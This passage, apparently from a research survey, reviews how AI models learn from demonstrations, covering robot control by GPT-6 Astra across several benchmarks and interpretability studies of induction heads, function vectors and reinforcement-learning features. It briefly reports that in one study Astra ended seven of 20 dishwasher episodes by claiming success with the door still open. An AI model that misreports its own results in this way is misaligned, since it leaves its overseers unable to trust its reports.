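These are individual runs, but the averages also differ between models. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per episode when the same version of a game repeated, but by only 2.2 when the details changed. Opus 5's improvement fell much less, from 4.1 to 3.5. The paper also reports that, in an office game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, whereas Sonnet 5 tested preferences again with each new boss.

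Knowing the rule didn't guarantee good play. In a game about a haunted inn, Opus 5 correctly listed which guests couldn't stay in which rooms, but then assigned rooms one guest at a time and left the last guest without a safe room. In the next episode, it kept suitable rooms free for guests with fewer options.

Stated rules also caused problems when they went beyond the evidence. In a game about making gems, one agent tried to combine jade with opal and failed. A separate step then rewrote the agent's instructions for later episodes to forbid all combinations of that kind, including one that would have worked. An agent that keeps the full record of earlier episodes can see that only one pair failed. Whether keeping the full record helps overall depends on the model. Kimi K3 did best with full records, while Opus 5 scored higher with two of the methods that condense them into lessons or instructions.

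## Using a demonstration in a changed scene

Unlike a player in a text game, who can get the answer from the rule alone, a robot must also work out where things are. If the mug is on the left in the demonstration but on the right in the test, a model that copies the recorded positions will close the gripper in the wrong place. A model that copies only the order of the steps may succeed if it can locate the mug.

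Several groups tested this with GPT-6 Astra in the autumn of 2026. Astra can control a robot to some extent without a demonstration. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* reports that it succeeded in 22.5% of episodes on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The best of 40 trained robot policies on the public leaderboard reached 19.3%, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.9% with the same software as Astra.

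A demonstration lowered success in one study, made no clear difference in another and raised success by up to 22 points in a third.

### 340 matched episodes

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* reports the largest comparison, which covers 34 RoboDojo tasks in ten layouts each. Astra attempted each of the 340 combinations under three conditions: without a demonstration, with one made of images and arm poses, and with one that described the same movements in prose. The demonstration always came from a different layout of the same task than the one Astra was attempting. The poses used the same coordinate system as Astra's commands.

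| Demonstration | Successes out of 340 | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 (22.9%) | | |
| Images and poses | 61 (17.9%) | 31 | 48 |
| Text | 44 (12.9%) | 18 | 52 |

McNemar's test suits such matched results. It ignores the combinations where the outcome stayed the same and asks whether the changes went equally often in both directions. If b outcomes improved and c got worse,

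z = |b − c| / √(b + c).

For images, z is 17/√79, or 1.9. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.06), so the evidence for a loss is borderline. For text, z is 34/√70, or 4.1 (p ≈ 0.00005), so the loss is clear.

The test treats all 340 combinations as independent, but a recording that misleads the model about a task can hurt its results on several layouts of that task. Counting by task instead weakens the image result further. Images helped on 7 tasks and hurt on 12, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time. Text helped on only one task.

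Demonstrations almost never helped Astra succeed at a task it couldn't already do. On the 15 tasks where it had failed in all ten layouts, it succeeded twice in 150 attempts with images and never with text. On the other 19 tasks, success fell from 41% to 31% with images and 23% with text. Part of that fall comes from selecting tasks where Astra had succeeded before, because some lucky successes would disappear in any rerun. The totals for all 34 tasks aren't affected by this selection.

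If Astra had relied only on prior knowledge, the recordings would have made no difference. The paper suggests that Astra may have transferred geometry from the recorded layout to the new one, which would be a form of copying. It also suggests that a demonstration adds little when the hard part is precise execution. That could explain why success didn't rise, but not why it fell. The paper doesn't establish what effect the format, the longer prompt or chance had.

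The version with recorded poses did less harm than the prose version, even though Astra could have copied those poses straight into its commands. This is some evidence against the idea that copying positions was the main cause of the harm. A better test would compare Astra's failed grasps with the recorded grasp positions, but the paper doesn't report one.

The runs without demonstrations also came from an earlier evaluation. The paper gives a limit of 100 decisions per episode, but Wang and colleagues write in *JustRUA* that the limit for the published run was 170. If they are right and the demonstration runs had only 100, the lower limit could explain some of the loss.

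### Plans that the model lacked

A demonstration helped far more when it supplied a plan that Astra didn't find on its own. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* used 26 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot on a movable base. For each task, a separate copy of Astra annotated one recording with a summary of the steps, 10 to 18 images, and the recorded positions and actions. The researchers compared runs with and without this material on two tasks, using the same 20 episodes each time.

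In the first task, the robot had to stand a picture frame upright against a pen holder. Astra succeeded once without the demonstration and 13 times with it, a difference too large to put down to chance. The demonstration showed the two arms sharing the work. After seeing it, Astra used both grippers to hold and transfer the frame in 17 episodes, including all 13 successes, compared with one episode without it.

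In the second task, the robot had to fit a gear between two others. Astra succeeded three times in each condition, but its failures differed. Without the demonstration, it left the gear outside the assembly. With the demonstration, it moved the gear to the right place and lowered it, but usually couldn't seat it. The demonstration improved Astra's plan but didn't make the last few millimetres of the insertion easier.

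Copying the order of the steps would be enough to explain the gain with the frame, if Astra found the objects with its cameras. A single recording can't show whether the expert always uses two hands or only for objects that one hand can't manage. Researchers could test which rule Astra inferred by giving it a small frame that one gripper can place easily.

The two tasks were case studies, so they don't show the average effect. Across all 26 tasks, Astra always had a demonstration and succeeded in 46.7% of episodes. Its success rate stayed between 44% and 51% whether the test changed the objects, the background, the wording of the instruction or all three. The paper concludes that what Astra takes from the demonstration transfers to new conditions. But the full set had no zero-shot baseline, so prior knowledge could explain the steady scores equally well. In a pilot without demonstrations,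 Astra put a bookmark and then a pen on an open book in all ten attempts, while two trained policies never completed both steps.

In some episodes, Astra didn't follow the recordings blindly. In one, the expert had put fruit into a large jug, but the instruction asked for a milkshake made directly in the cup. Astra wrote that it should carry the fruit to "the small cup, not the large jug". It also missed steps it should have copied. The dishwasher recording ended with the door closed, yet Astra ended seven of 20 episodes by claiming success with the door still open. It wrote that it would close the door after loading in only one episode, the only one it completed.

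### A handover found in coordinates

Wang and colleagues tested demonstrations on all 42 RoboDojo tasks, with 111 episodes per condition. They took the recordings from RoboDawn, another system that guides Astra with demonstrations, and showed them either as images without commands or as a text of poses and commands.

| | No demonstration | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (0 to 100) | 38.0 | 39.9 | 35.2 |
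| Full successes (%) | 31.0 | 35.8 | 29.0 |
| Score on precision tasks | 25.0 | 22.8 | 11.6 |
| Score on memory tasks | 49.6 | 70.0 | 55.4 |
| Handovers by way of the table | 9 | 15 | 13 |
| Dropped objects | 26 | 20 | 17 |
| Grasps that closed on nothing | 47 | 50 | 53 |

The last three rows count events in 42 of the episodes. Wang and colleagues estimate that the overall score has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The difference between two independent runs would then have a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, which is larger than either change in the overall score. Using the same layouts in each condition should reduce this noise, but Wang and colleagues ran each condition only once. The large gain on memory tasks is also uncertain, because Astra scored 67.3 on them without a demonstration at a higher reasoning setting.

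The demonstrations changed Astra's behaviour more clearly than its scores. In the make_kong task, the robot has to flip a tile and add it to a row, but a single arm can't reach the angle needed to flip the tile and still place it. Without a demonstration, Astra never passed the tile to the other arm. With either version of the demonstration, one arm put the tile down in the middle of the table and the other picked it up.

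The text version listed the left gripper opening at one point and the right gripper later closing at the same point, but didn't describe this as a handover. Astra still reproduced the manoeuvre, so it could extract part of a plan from numbers. This isn't strong evidence that it inferred a general rule, because the middle of the table is in the same place in every layout, and copying the handover's coordinates would have worked as well.

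Both runs still scored zero. The expert had held the tile upright for the final push into the row. Astra didn't copy that grip and knocked the row over.

### Eight formats compared

*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* found that the effect of a demonstration depended heavily on its format. The researchers ran each of five difficult tasks from LIBERO-Plus, which alters the LIBERO robot tasks in seven ways, ten times per format. The demonstrations were recordings of the same tasks under different alterations.

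| Material in the prompt | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| No demonstration | 64 |
| First and last images | 46 |
| Images from the whole recording | 64 |
| Written steps | 78 |
| Actions, with first and last images | 66 |
| Actions, with images from the whole recording | 82 |
| Actions, with written steps | 82 |
| Actions, images from the whole recording and written steps | 86 |

Each row has 50 episodes, so most differences between single rows are uncertain. The effect of including the recorded actions in the prompt is more reliable, because three pairs of rows differ only in that respect. Averaged over those pairs, success was 63% without the actions and 77% with them (p ≈ 0.008, again treating episodes as independent).

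The paper's examples suggest how the formats helped. In one task, the robot had to take a bowl from a drawer, but without a demonstration Astra went for another bowl on top of the cabinet. With either images or written steps, it went for the right bowl. The cabinet blocked its grasp when it had images alone, while with the written steps it found an approach that worked. In a microwave task, Astra kept reaching for a mug from above, and the door blocked the arm. With the recorded actions, it turned the arm and completed the task.

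The researchers say that Astra adapted the actions to the scene instead of replaying them. But some of the changes in LIBERO-Plus, such as lighting, background and image noise, don't move any objects, so exact coordinates from the recording would still be right. Because the table doesn't separate these cases from new layouts, we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from copying.

The form of the commands may also matter. In this study, Astra specified how far to move from the current position, whereas in the RoboDojo comparisons it specified positions in the room. A recorded movement such as "five centimetres down, then close" can work wherever the object is, as long as the gripper starts above it. If the recorded actions had this form, copying them would have been much less likely to fail than copying positions.

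The studies also differ in what they call "text". The text that helped here was a short list of steps. In the 340 matched episodes it was a prose account of a trajectory, and in *JustRUA* it was a long list of coordinates and commands. Only the short list of steps gives the model a plan without making it search for one.

Astra's success also depended on the form of the sensor readings. On five tasks that depend on touch, it succeeded in 14% of attempts with camera images alone, 30% when it also had images from touch sensors, and 50% when it had written force readings instead of the touch images. Astra evidently used force information better as numbers than as pictures. A model that does poorly with a picture-only demonstration may therefore have trouble reading the pictures as well as inferring what to do.

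### Showing one part at a time

The studies so far put the whole demonstration in the prompt before the robot moved. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets Astra open parts of the demonstration when needed. Astra calls a trained robot policy for grasping, so it doesn't control the robot directly, and the results are more about planning and supervising a movement than producing one.

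The system divides a recording at events such as grasps, releases and the closing of a door. Before the robot moves, Astra looks at a written outline of the task's phases, an index of key moments and 16 images that span the task. During the task, it can open a clip of up to 20 frames showing the current step, for example just before closing the gripper or after a failed grasp.

In a set of long tasks where objects had swapped positions, success rose from 72% to 84%. According to the paper, showing fixed images or the whole video from the same recording raised success on the long tasks by at most two points. This suggests that access to the recording at the right moment matters.

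The evidence for that set is limited. The 72% comes from 100 episodes published by another group, and the 84% from 50 new ones. A difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. Across all eight sets in the benchmark, success rose from 92.6% to 96.5%, which is harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.008). Bao and colleagues also ran both versions themselves on 120 altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus, using the same starting states, and success rose from 86.7% to 95.8%.

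*VICTR* provides related evidence from a trained policy. At each decision, the system picks one short segment from ten demonstrations and gives it to a policy trained to use such segments. Choosing the segment that looks most like the current scene can go wrong, because a gripper above a table may look much the same before it picks something up as after it has put it down. The system therefore estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1 and picks the segment i that minimises

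|v − vᵢ|,

where v is the estimated progress now and vᵢ is the estimated progress at the start of the segment.

According to the paper's list of contributions, choosing segments by progress gave a 25.0% success rate on eight unfamiliar tasks with a real robot, compared with 15.0% for choosing by appearance and 2.7% for a policy fine-tuned without demonstrations in its prompt. The abstract instead gives 23.8% for choosing by progress and 6.2% for the fine-tuned policy. Both sets of figures show a large gain over the fine-tuned policy, but this network, unlike Astra, was specially trained to use the segments.

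### Instructions about copying coordinates

Most of these studies discouraged Astra from copying positions, though in different ways:

- Wang and colleagues told it to follow the order and geometry instead of the coordinates.
- The EBench prompt told it to "transfer the sequence and relative geometry" and base its commands on the current images and robot state.
- Bao and colleagues told it to find every object again with its own cameras.
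- *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* describes the demonstration as a guide to the order of steps and the way to make contact, with the movements based on current observations. This is a description of the method, so the wording Astra received may have been different.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* prints much of its prompt but no instruction of this kind, and it reports the statistically clearest loss from a demonstration. The missing instruction might explain some of that loss, but the studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues gave a clear instruction, and their text demonstration still didn't help overall.

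Telling a model to keep the order and recalculate the positions gives it part of the rule for using a demonstration, so a success doesn't by itself show that the model inferred the whole rule. Researchers could measure how much the instruction contributes by rerunning the 340 matched episodes with and without that sentence.

### Reversed axes and mirrored images

Astra can also learn from the results of its own movements. To test this, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* disturbed the robot's cameras or commands without giving Astra a demonstration or an explanation. Astra had one attempt to pick up a named object in each of eight layouts. It had succeeded in all eight when nothing was disturbed.

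| Disturbance | Successes out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Images turned upside down | 8 |
| Images mirrored left to right | 6 |
| No view from the head camera | 6 |
| View from the right wrist only | 3 |
| Random error in every movement, 10 cm on average | 3 |
| Reversed coordinate axes | 4 |

The researchers chose these layouts because Astra could solve them, so the undisturbed result overstates how reliably it does the task. In the full evaluation, Astra solved this task in 42 of 50 episodes, and a repeat without any disturbance might well have produced seven successes instead of eight. The six successes with mirrored images are therefore no evidence that mirroring did harm. The result of four successes is more likely to be a real drop, because if Astra succeeded 84% of the time in each layout, it would get four or fewer only about 3% of the time.

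Reversing the axes is like reversing the motor in the trolley example. A controller that used the normal coordinates and ignored the results would keep sending the arm to the wrong place. In one successful episode, Astra moved the arm, looked at the wrist camera and wrote that its "forward/back estimate was reversed". Its next command was for a position out of reach, but after further corrections it picked up the scissors on its 19th decision.

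This is good evidence that Astra used feedback, but weaker evidence that it worked out the new coordinate system from feedback alone. The tool description listed the permitted range for each coordinate, and those ranges were reversed too, so Astra could have guessed part of the change before moving. The permitted height, for example, ran from −1.565 to −0.7 metres instead of from 0.7 to 1.565.

Correcting an error is also different from learning its cause. A driver whose car pulls to the left can stay on the road by steering back each time it drifts, or by learning to hold the wheel slightly to the right. Astra succeeded three times with random movement errors by correction alone, since each error was independent of the last and there was no pattern to learn.

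If Astra had learned the reversed axes, its later movements should have started in the right direction more often than its early ones, and removing the early part of the episode from the prompt should have brought the mistakes back. The researchers report neither comparison, and they say their results don't distinguish adaptation from ordinary feedback control.

An episode in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* comes a little closer to learning. An apple slipped from the gripper while the robot's base was moving. Astra inferred the slip from the closed fingers and picked the apple up again. It then changed its plan and carried the apple with the arm alone, without moving the base. One episode can't show whether Astra had linked the slip to the moving base or just tried something else.

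### Content, format, timing or execution

In many cases, demonstrations didn't help because Astra's difficulty was in execution. In *JustRUA*, its grasps closed on nothing about as often with a demonstration as without one. When Wang and colleagues instead gave Astra images of the estimated distance to each surface, such grasps fell from 41 to 16. They then let Astra calculate positions with code and removed the limit of 100 decisions, and the overall score reached 50.3. Information about the current scene helped much more than a recording of another one. The gear task also suggests a limit in execution, since Astra brought the gear to the right place but couldn't seat it.

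The content of the demonstration matters most when Astra lacks a workable plan, as it did with the picture frame. In the two RoboDojo studies, a recording had less to add because the prompts already described each task and how the benchmark scored it. The ablation on LIBERO-Plus started from a bare instruction, which may be one reason its gains were larger. But the descriptions in the prompts can't explain why demonstrations lowered success in the 340 matched episodes.

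Format is a plausible cause of that loss, especially as the prose did more harm than the images. Copied geometry and the longer prompt are also plausible causes. When the demonstration was supplied can't explain why the RoboDojo studies and the ablation disagree, because all of them supplied it before the first movement. Timing might explain why Bao and colleagues' system did better with the same recording when Astra could open clips as needed.

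Researchers could separate some of these causes by editing one recording. If they shifted every recorded position by ten centimetres and left the test scene alone, a model that copies positions would shift its grasps too, while a model that takes only the order of steps from the recording would not. They could then edit the recording to show a habit that Astra has no other reason to adopt, such as always gripping an object on the side nearest a red marker. If Astra did the same after both the object and the marker had moved, neither copied positions nor prior knowledge would explain it.

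## What happens inside the model

Two models can compute the same push for the trolley in different ways. If a model's weights are public, researchers can examine the computation and change parts of it to see whether the action changes.

Language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers (its activations) and update that list layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads compare the current token with earlier ones and add information from the best matches to the current token's activations.

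### Copying an action with two heads

Suppose the shower log in the prompt is "cold left warm wait cold" and the model has to supply the next word. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads can produce "left":

1. In one layer, a head copies information from each token to the next one. The activations for "left" now include the fact that "cold" came just before it.
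2. In a later layer, a second head, the induction head, compares the final "cold" with this information and finds a match at "left".
3. The induction head copies "left" forward, which makes it more probable as the next word.

The same steps work on random tokens, so they don't require a rule or any knowledge of showers. On this log they act as a lookup table. If the last word were "chilly", there would be no exact match.

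Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models also match tokens that are merely similar, so that "chilly" could lead to "left" too. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found an induction head that matched categories. The prompt contained lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. When the model labelled a new line, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the same type. The head often skipped lines that shared a word with the new one but belonged to another type.

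This head copies a label, but the label it copies depends on the rule. If a model measures similarity by exactly the features the expert uses, copying gives the same answers as the rule except where the prompt doesn't contain the right action, as at the trolley state (−1, 0).

It is less clear how much large models depend on induction heads. In small models made only of attention layers, removing these heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence, such as induction heads forming during training just as in-context learning suddenly improved. They also measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. A model can do better on this measure by repeating names and phrases from earlier in the text, which isn't the same as learning a task from examples.

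### Vectors that carry a task

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) used task accuracy to compare induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output seems to represent the task as a whole. To find the function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts for one task, such as naming the capital of a country. They then inserted the average into a prompt with shuffled answers and checked whether the right answer became more probable.

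In 12 models with up to seven billion parameters, removing the function-vector heads lowered accuracy most. Removing induction heads also lowered it somewhat, but largely because some of them were function-vector heads too. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing only the other induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads.

Induction heads can still matter in some tasks. The right answer never appeared in the prompts that Yin and Steinhardt used, so a head that copies tokens couldn't have supplied it. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used artificial token sequences, which a model has to learn from the prompt. Removing all the induction heads reduced two small models to chance performance and severely hurt a third model, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

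A function vector may only identify a task the model already learned in training, as the prior-knowledge view predicts, so it isn't evidence that the model inferred a rule. For example, a model prompted with "France: Paris" has already learned other capitals. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that such vectors form as weighted sums of the demonstrations. A weighted sum could simply blend the examples together, but with suitable weights it could also contain the information needed for a rule.

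### Learning to add one too many

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) chose a rule that models are unlikely to know from training. The answer to every sum is one too high, as in 1+1=3 and 2+2=5. A model that infers the rule should complete 3+3 with 7, while one that relies on ordinary arithmetic should answer 6.

The first test covered six models and used numbers up to 999. It excluded the right answer from the examples, so the models couldn't get it by copying. All six learned the rule to some extent, and Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples.

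They then traced the computation in Gemma-2 9B, using single-digit sums. In their account, the model computes the ordinary answer, 2, before it reads "3" in the first example. When it reads the "3", some attention heads register the difference. At the end of the prompt, other heads retrieve that difference and shift the answer from 6 to 7. This resembles the two-step circuit of an induction head, except that it carries "+1" forward instead of a token.

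To test this account, Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six of the retrieving heads with the outputs those heads produce after ordinary sums. Accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Doing the same to six random heads had hardly any effect.

They also added the output of these six heads and three weaker ones to an unrelated prompt, "2=2, 3=", which should end in 3. This made 4 more probable, and the heads had the corresponding effect on other digits. The heads therefore carried an operation that works on different inputs, not a stored answer. This is the clearest internal evidence that a model can take a rule from examples, although the model still relied on its training to do the arithmetic. A controller could likewise reverse a remembered rule when the demonstrations show a reversed motor.

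In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied a rule that doesn't depend on knowledge of the items. Each prompt contained two triples of arbitrary tokens, such as "cup net cup" and "oil tea oil", followed by an incomplete one, such as "fork hat". Here the answer is "fork", because the third item repeats the first. In other prompts, the third item repeated the second. Llama 3 70B was right 95% of the time.

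They found three groups of heads. Heads in early layers represent each item by its role, such as "same as the first", regardless of the word. Heads in middle layers predict which role comes next, much as an induction head predicts a token. Heads in later layers then find the word with that role in the incomplete triple. When the researchers transplanted activations from a prompt with one rule into a prompt with the other, the model's preference shifted towards the transplanted rule's answer. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that three heads in the first layer of another model have the properties of the early group.

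In this case, copying and rule inference are hard to separate even in principle, because the middle heads repeat a pattern of roles from the examples, and repeating that pattern amounts to following the rule.

### Signs of reinforcement learning

In control, actions also have delayed consequences. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama 3 70B for a quantity that some learning programs use to deal with them. Such a program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, it calculates the temporal-difference error,

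δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ again discounts later rewards. It then adds a fraction α of this error to the old estimate.

In the study's first task, the model chooses left or right to reach an apple or an orange, which earns no points, then chooses left or right again for points. Suppose the program estimates that the move to the apple is worth 2 and the best move from there is worth 6. With the study's values of γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the error is 0 + 0.99 × 6 − 2 = 3.94, and the estimate for the first move rises from 2 to 2.39. A program that counts only immediate rewards would calculate an error of −2 and lower that estimate to 1.8.

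Llama played 30 episodes in each of 100 runs, with random moves in the first seven episodes, and often found the best route. A program that also counts future rewards (γ = 0.99) predicted its choices better than one that counts only immediate rewards. A program that predicted that Llama would repeat its most frequent past choices did worse than guessing.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a model's activations as combinations of a few features. One feature in the 34th of Llama's 80 layers had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error, meaning the two share about a third of their variation. It was the best match among many features, so chance may have inflated the correlation.

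A correlation doesn't show that the model uses the feature, so the researchers set the feature to zero while Llama played. This lowered Llama's score and made its choices less like the learning program's. Setting the least correlated feature to zero didn't make Llama's choices less like the program's. This is evidence that the first feature affects Llama's choices, but the control is weak because Llama may hardly use a feature chosen for its low correlation.

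### Predicting another agent's moves

The second task is closer to imitation. Llama read the record of a program learning to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid and predicted its moves. Setting four matching features to zero made the predictions clearly worse, while zeroing control features had little effect.

Llama also predicted the moves better with the true rewards than with random ones. However, random rewards could mislead a model as well as deprive it of information, so removing the rewards is a fairer control. Removing them made no difference early in the record, and later it lowered the probability Llama gave the right move by less than 10 percentage points.

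Demircan and colleagues also considered a simple copier, which repeats the move made in the same square during the best episode. On the small grid, where every episode started in the same square, its predictions were very similar to Llama's. On a seven-by-seven grid with random starting squares, the copier did about as well as chance, while Llama still learned to predict the moves. This rules out copying from the best episode alone. But a better copier could use the latest move made in that square in any episode, and the researchers don't report how well it would predict the moves.

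Like many demonstrations, the third task contained no rewards. Llama read a random walk through 15 named places, each connected to four others, and had to predict the next place. Its features matched estimates of which places the walk would visit over the longer run better than they matched a table of single steps. Temporal-difference learning can produce such estimates without rewards.

Setting one of these features to zero lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The best possible score is 25%, and random guessing among the 15 places would score 6.7%. Llama kept more than two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, so most of its ability didn't depend on that feature alone.

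A model can evidently contain a useful quantity without using it well. Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B had features similar to Llama's, but both did worse than Llama on the apple-and-orange task, and the learning programs predicted their choices less accurately.

Other transformers may learn from rewards differently. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2025) studied networks trained specifically to learn from rewards. In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), Fang trained a transformer on planning tasks and found that its strategy matched no standard method. The network stored intermediate results while reading its past experience and retrieved them when it had to act.

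### Estimating action values from the prompt

A transformer could also do better than copying by fitting an equation to its prompt. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how one attention layer could do this and reports an experiment on a full language model. Both concern Markov decision problems, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

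The theorem covers a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear step. It assumes that the value of the best possible play after each action is a weighted sum of known features. The prompt lists the features x₁, …, x_M of M state–action pairs together with their optimal values y₁, …, y_M. After training on many such prompts, the layer estimates the value of a new pair with features x as

Q̂(x) = xᵀ Γ⁻¹ (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

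where Γ is a matrix learned in training that corrects for the typical size of the features and the relations between them. This is close to ordinary linear regression.

With a single feature, Γ is a number. Suppose the prompt contains x = 1 with value 3 and x = 2 with value 6. The average of yᵢxᵢ is (3 + 12)/2 = 7.5. After training on long prompts, Γ is close to the average of x², which is 2.5 if these two examples are typical. The layer then estimates a weight of 7.5/2.5 = 3 and predicts 12 for x = 4. The largest value in the prompt is 6, so the layer can predict values outside the range of the examples even though it combines them in a sum.

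The formula comes from earlier work on regression. Zhang and colleagues add a bound on the reward lost by choosing the action with the highest estimated value. If later rewards count fully, the expected loss over T steps is at most 2T√(Cε). Here ε is the average squared error of the estimates, which shrinks with more examples in the prompt and longer training prompts. C allows for larger errors in the states the model's own actions lead to. The proof assumes C is limited, so it doesn't show that the model avoids drifting into states where its estimates are poor. The theorem also assumes the prompt contains the optimal values, whereas a recording of an expert shows only the expert's actions.

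The experiment tested Llama-2-7B, a 32-layer model, both as released and after fine-tuning (further training of added weights) on 3,200 similar tasks. At each step, the model had to choose between charging a battery and using the energy to earn rewards. Its prompt contained two recorded episodes from the same task, with observations, actions and rewards.

Share of the best possible reward that each policy missed (%):

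| Steps per episode | Random actions | Llama as released, expert recordings | Fine-tuned, expert recordings | Fine-tuned, recordings of random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.6 | 15.9 | 3 | About 20 |
| 10 | 49.6 | 31.1 | 15 | About 20 |
| 15 | 46.4 | 43.2 | 15 | About 20 |

In the longest episodes, the released model was barely better than random, while the fine-tuned model did much better even when the recordings showed random play, which still shows how the battery responds but contains no expert to imitate. The tasks differed only in how reliably each action worked, so fine-tuning may have stored a policy that suits most of them. Zhang and colleagues don't report a zero-shot baseline, which would help show whether it did.

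The paper doesn't test whether Llama's attention layers estimate action values. The theorem shows that one simplified layer can do so under certain conditions, and the experiment shows that fine-tuning improves decisions. Neither result shows that the fine-tuned model makes decisions the way the theorem describes.

### Transplanting a control rule

The models in these studies are much weaker than those that controlled robots in 2026, and some were trained specifically for the task. OpenAI hasn't published the weights of GPT-6 Astra, so outside researchers can't repeat such experiments on it. Nobody seems to have published a comparable analysis of a language model that controls a robot from demonstrations, even one with open weights.

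The trolley would be a good first test. Researchers could give an open model one prompt with demonstrations on the normal motor and another with demonstrations on the reversed motor, then look for attention heads that respond to the difference. They could record these heads' output on the reversed-motor prompt with the trolley at (−1, 0), where the right command is −2, and insert it into the model's run on the normal-motor prompt.

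If the model then answers −2, the heads may be carrying either the reversed rule or just the command "−2". Transplanting the same output with the trolley at (1, −2) would show which. A stored command would still give −2, but the reversed rule would give 2 × 1 + 3 × (−2) = −4.
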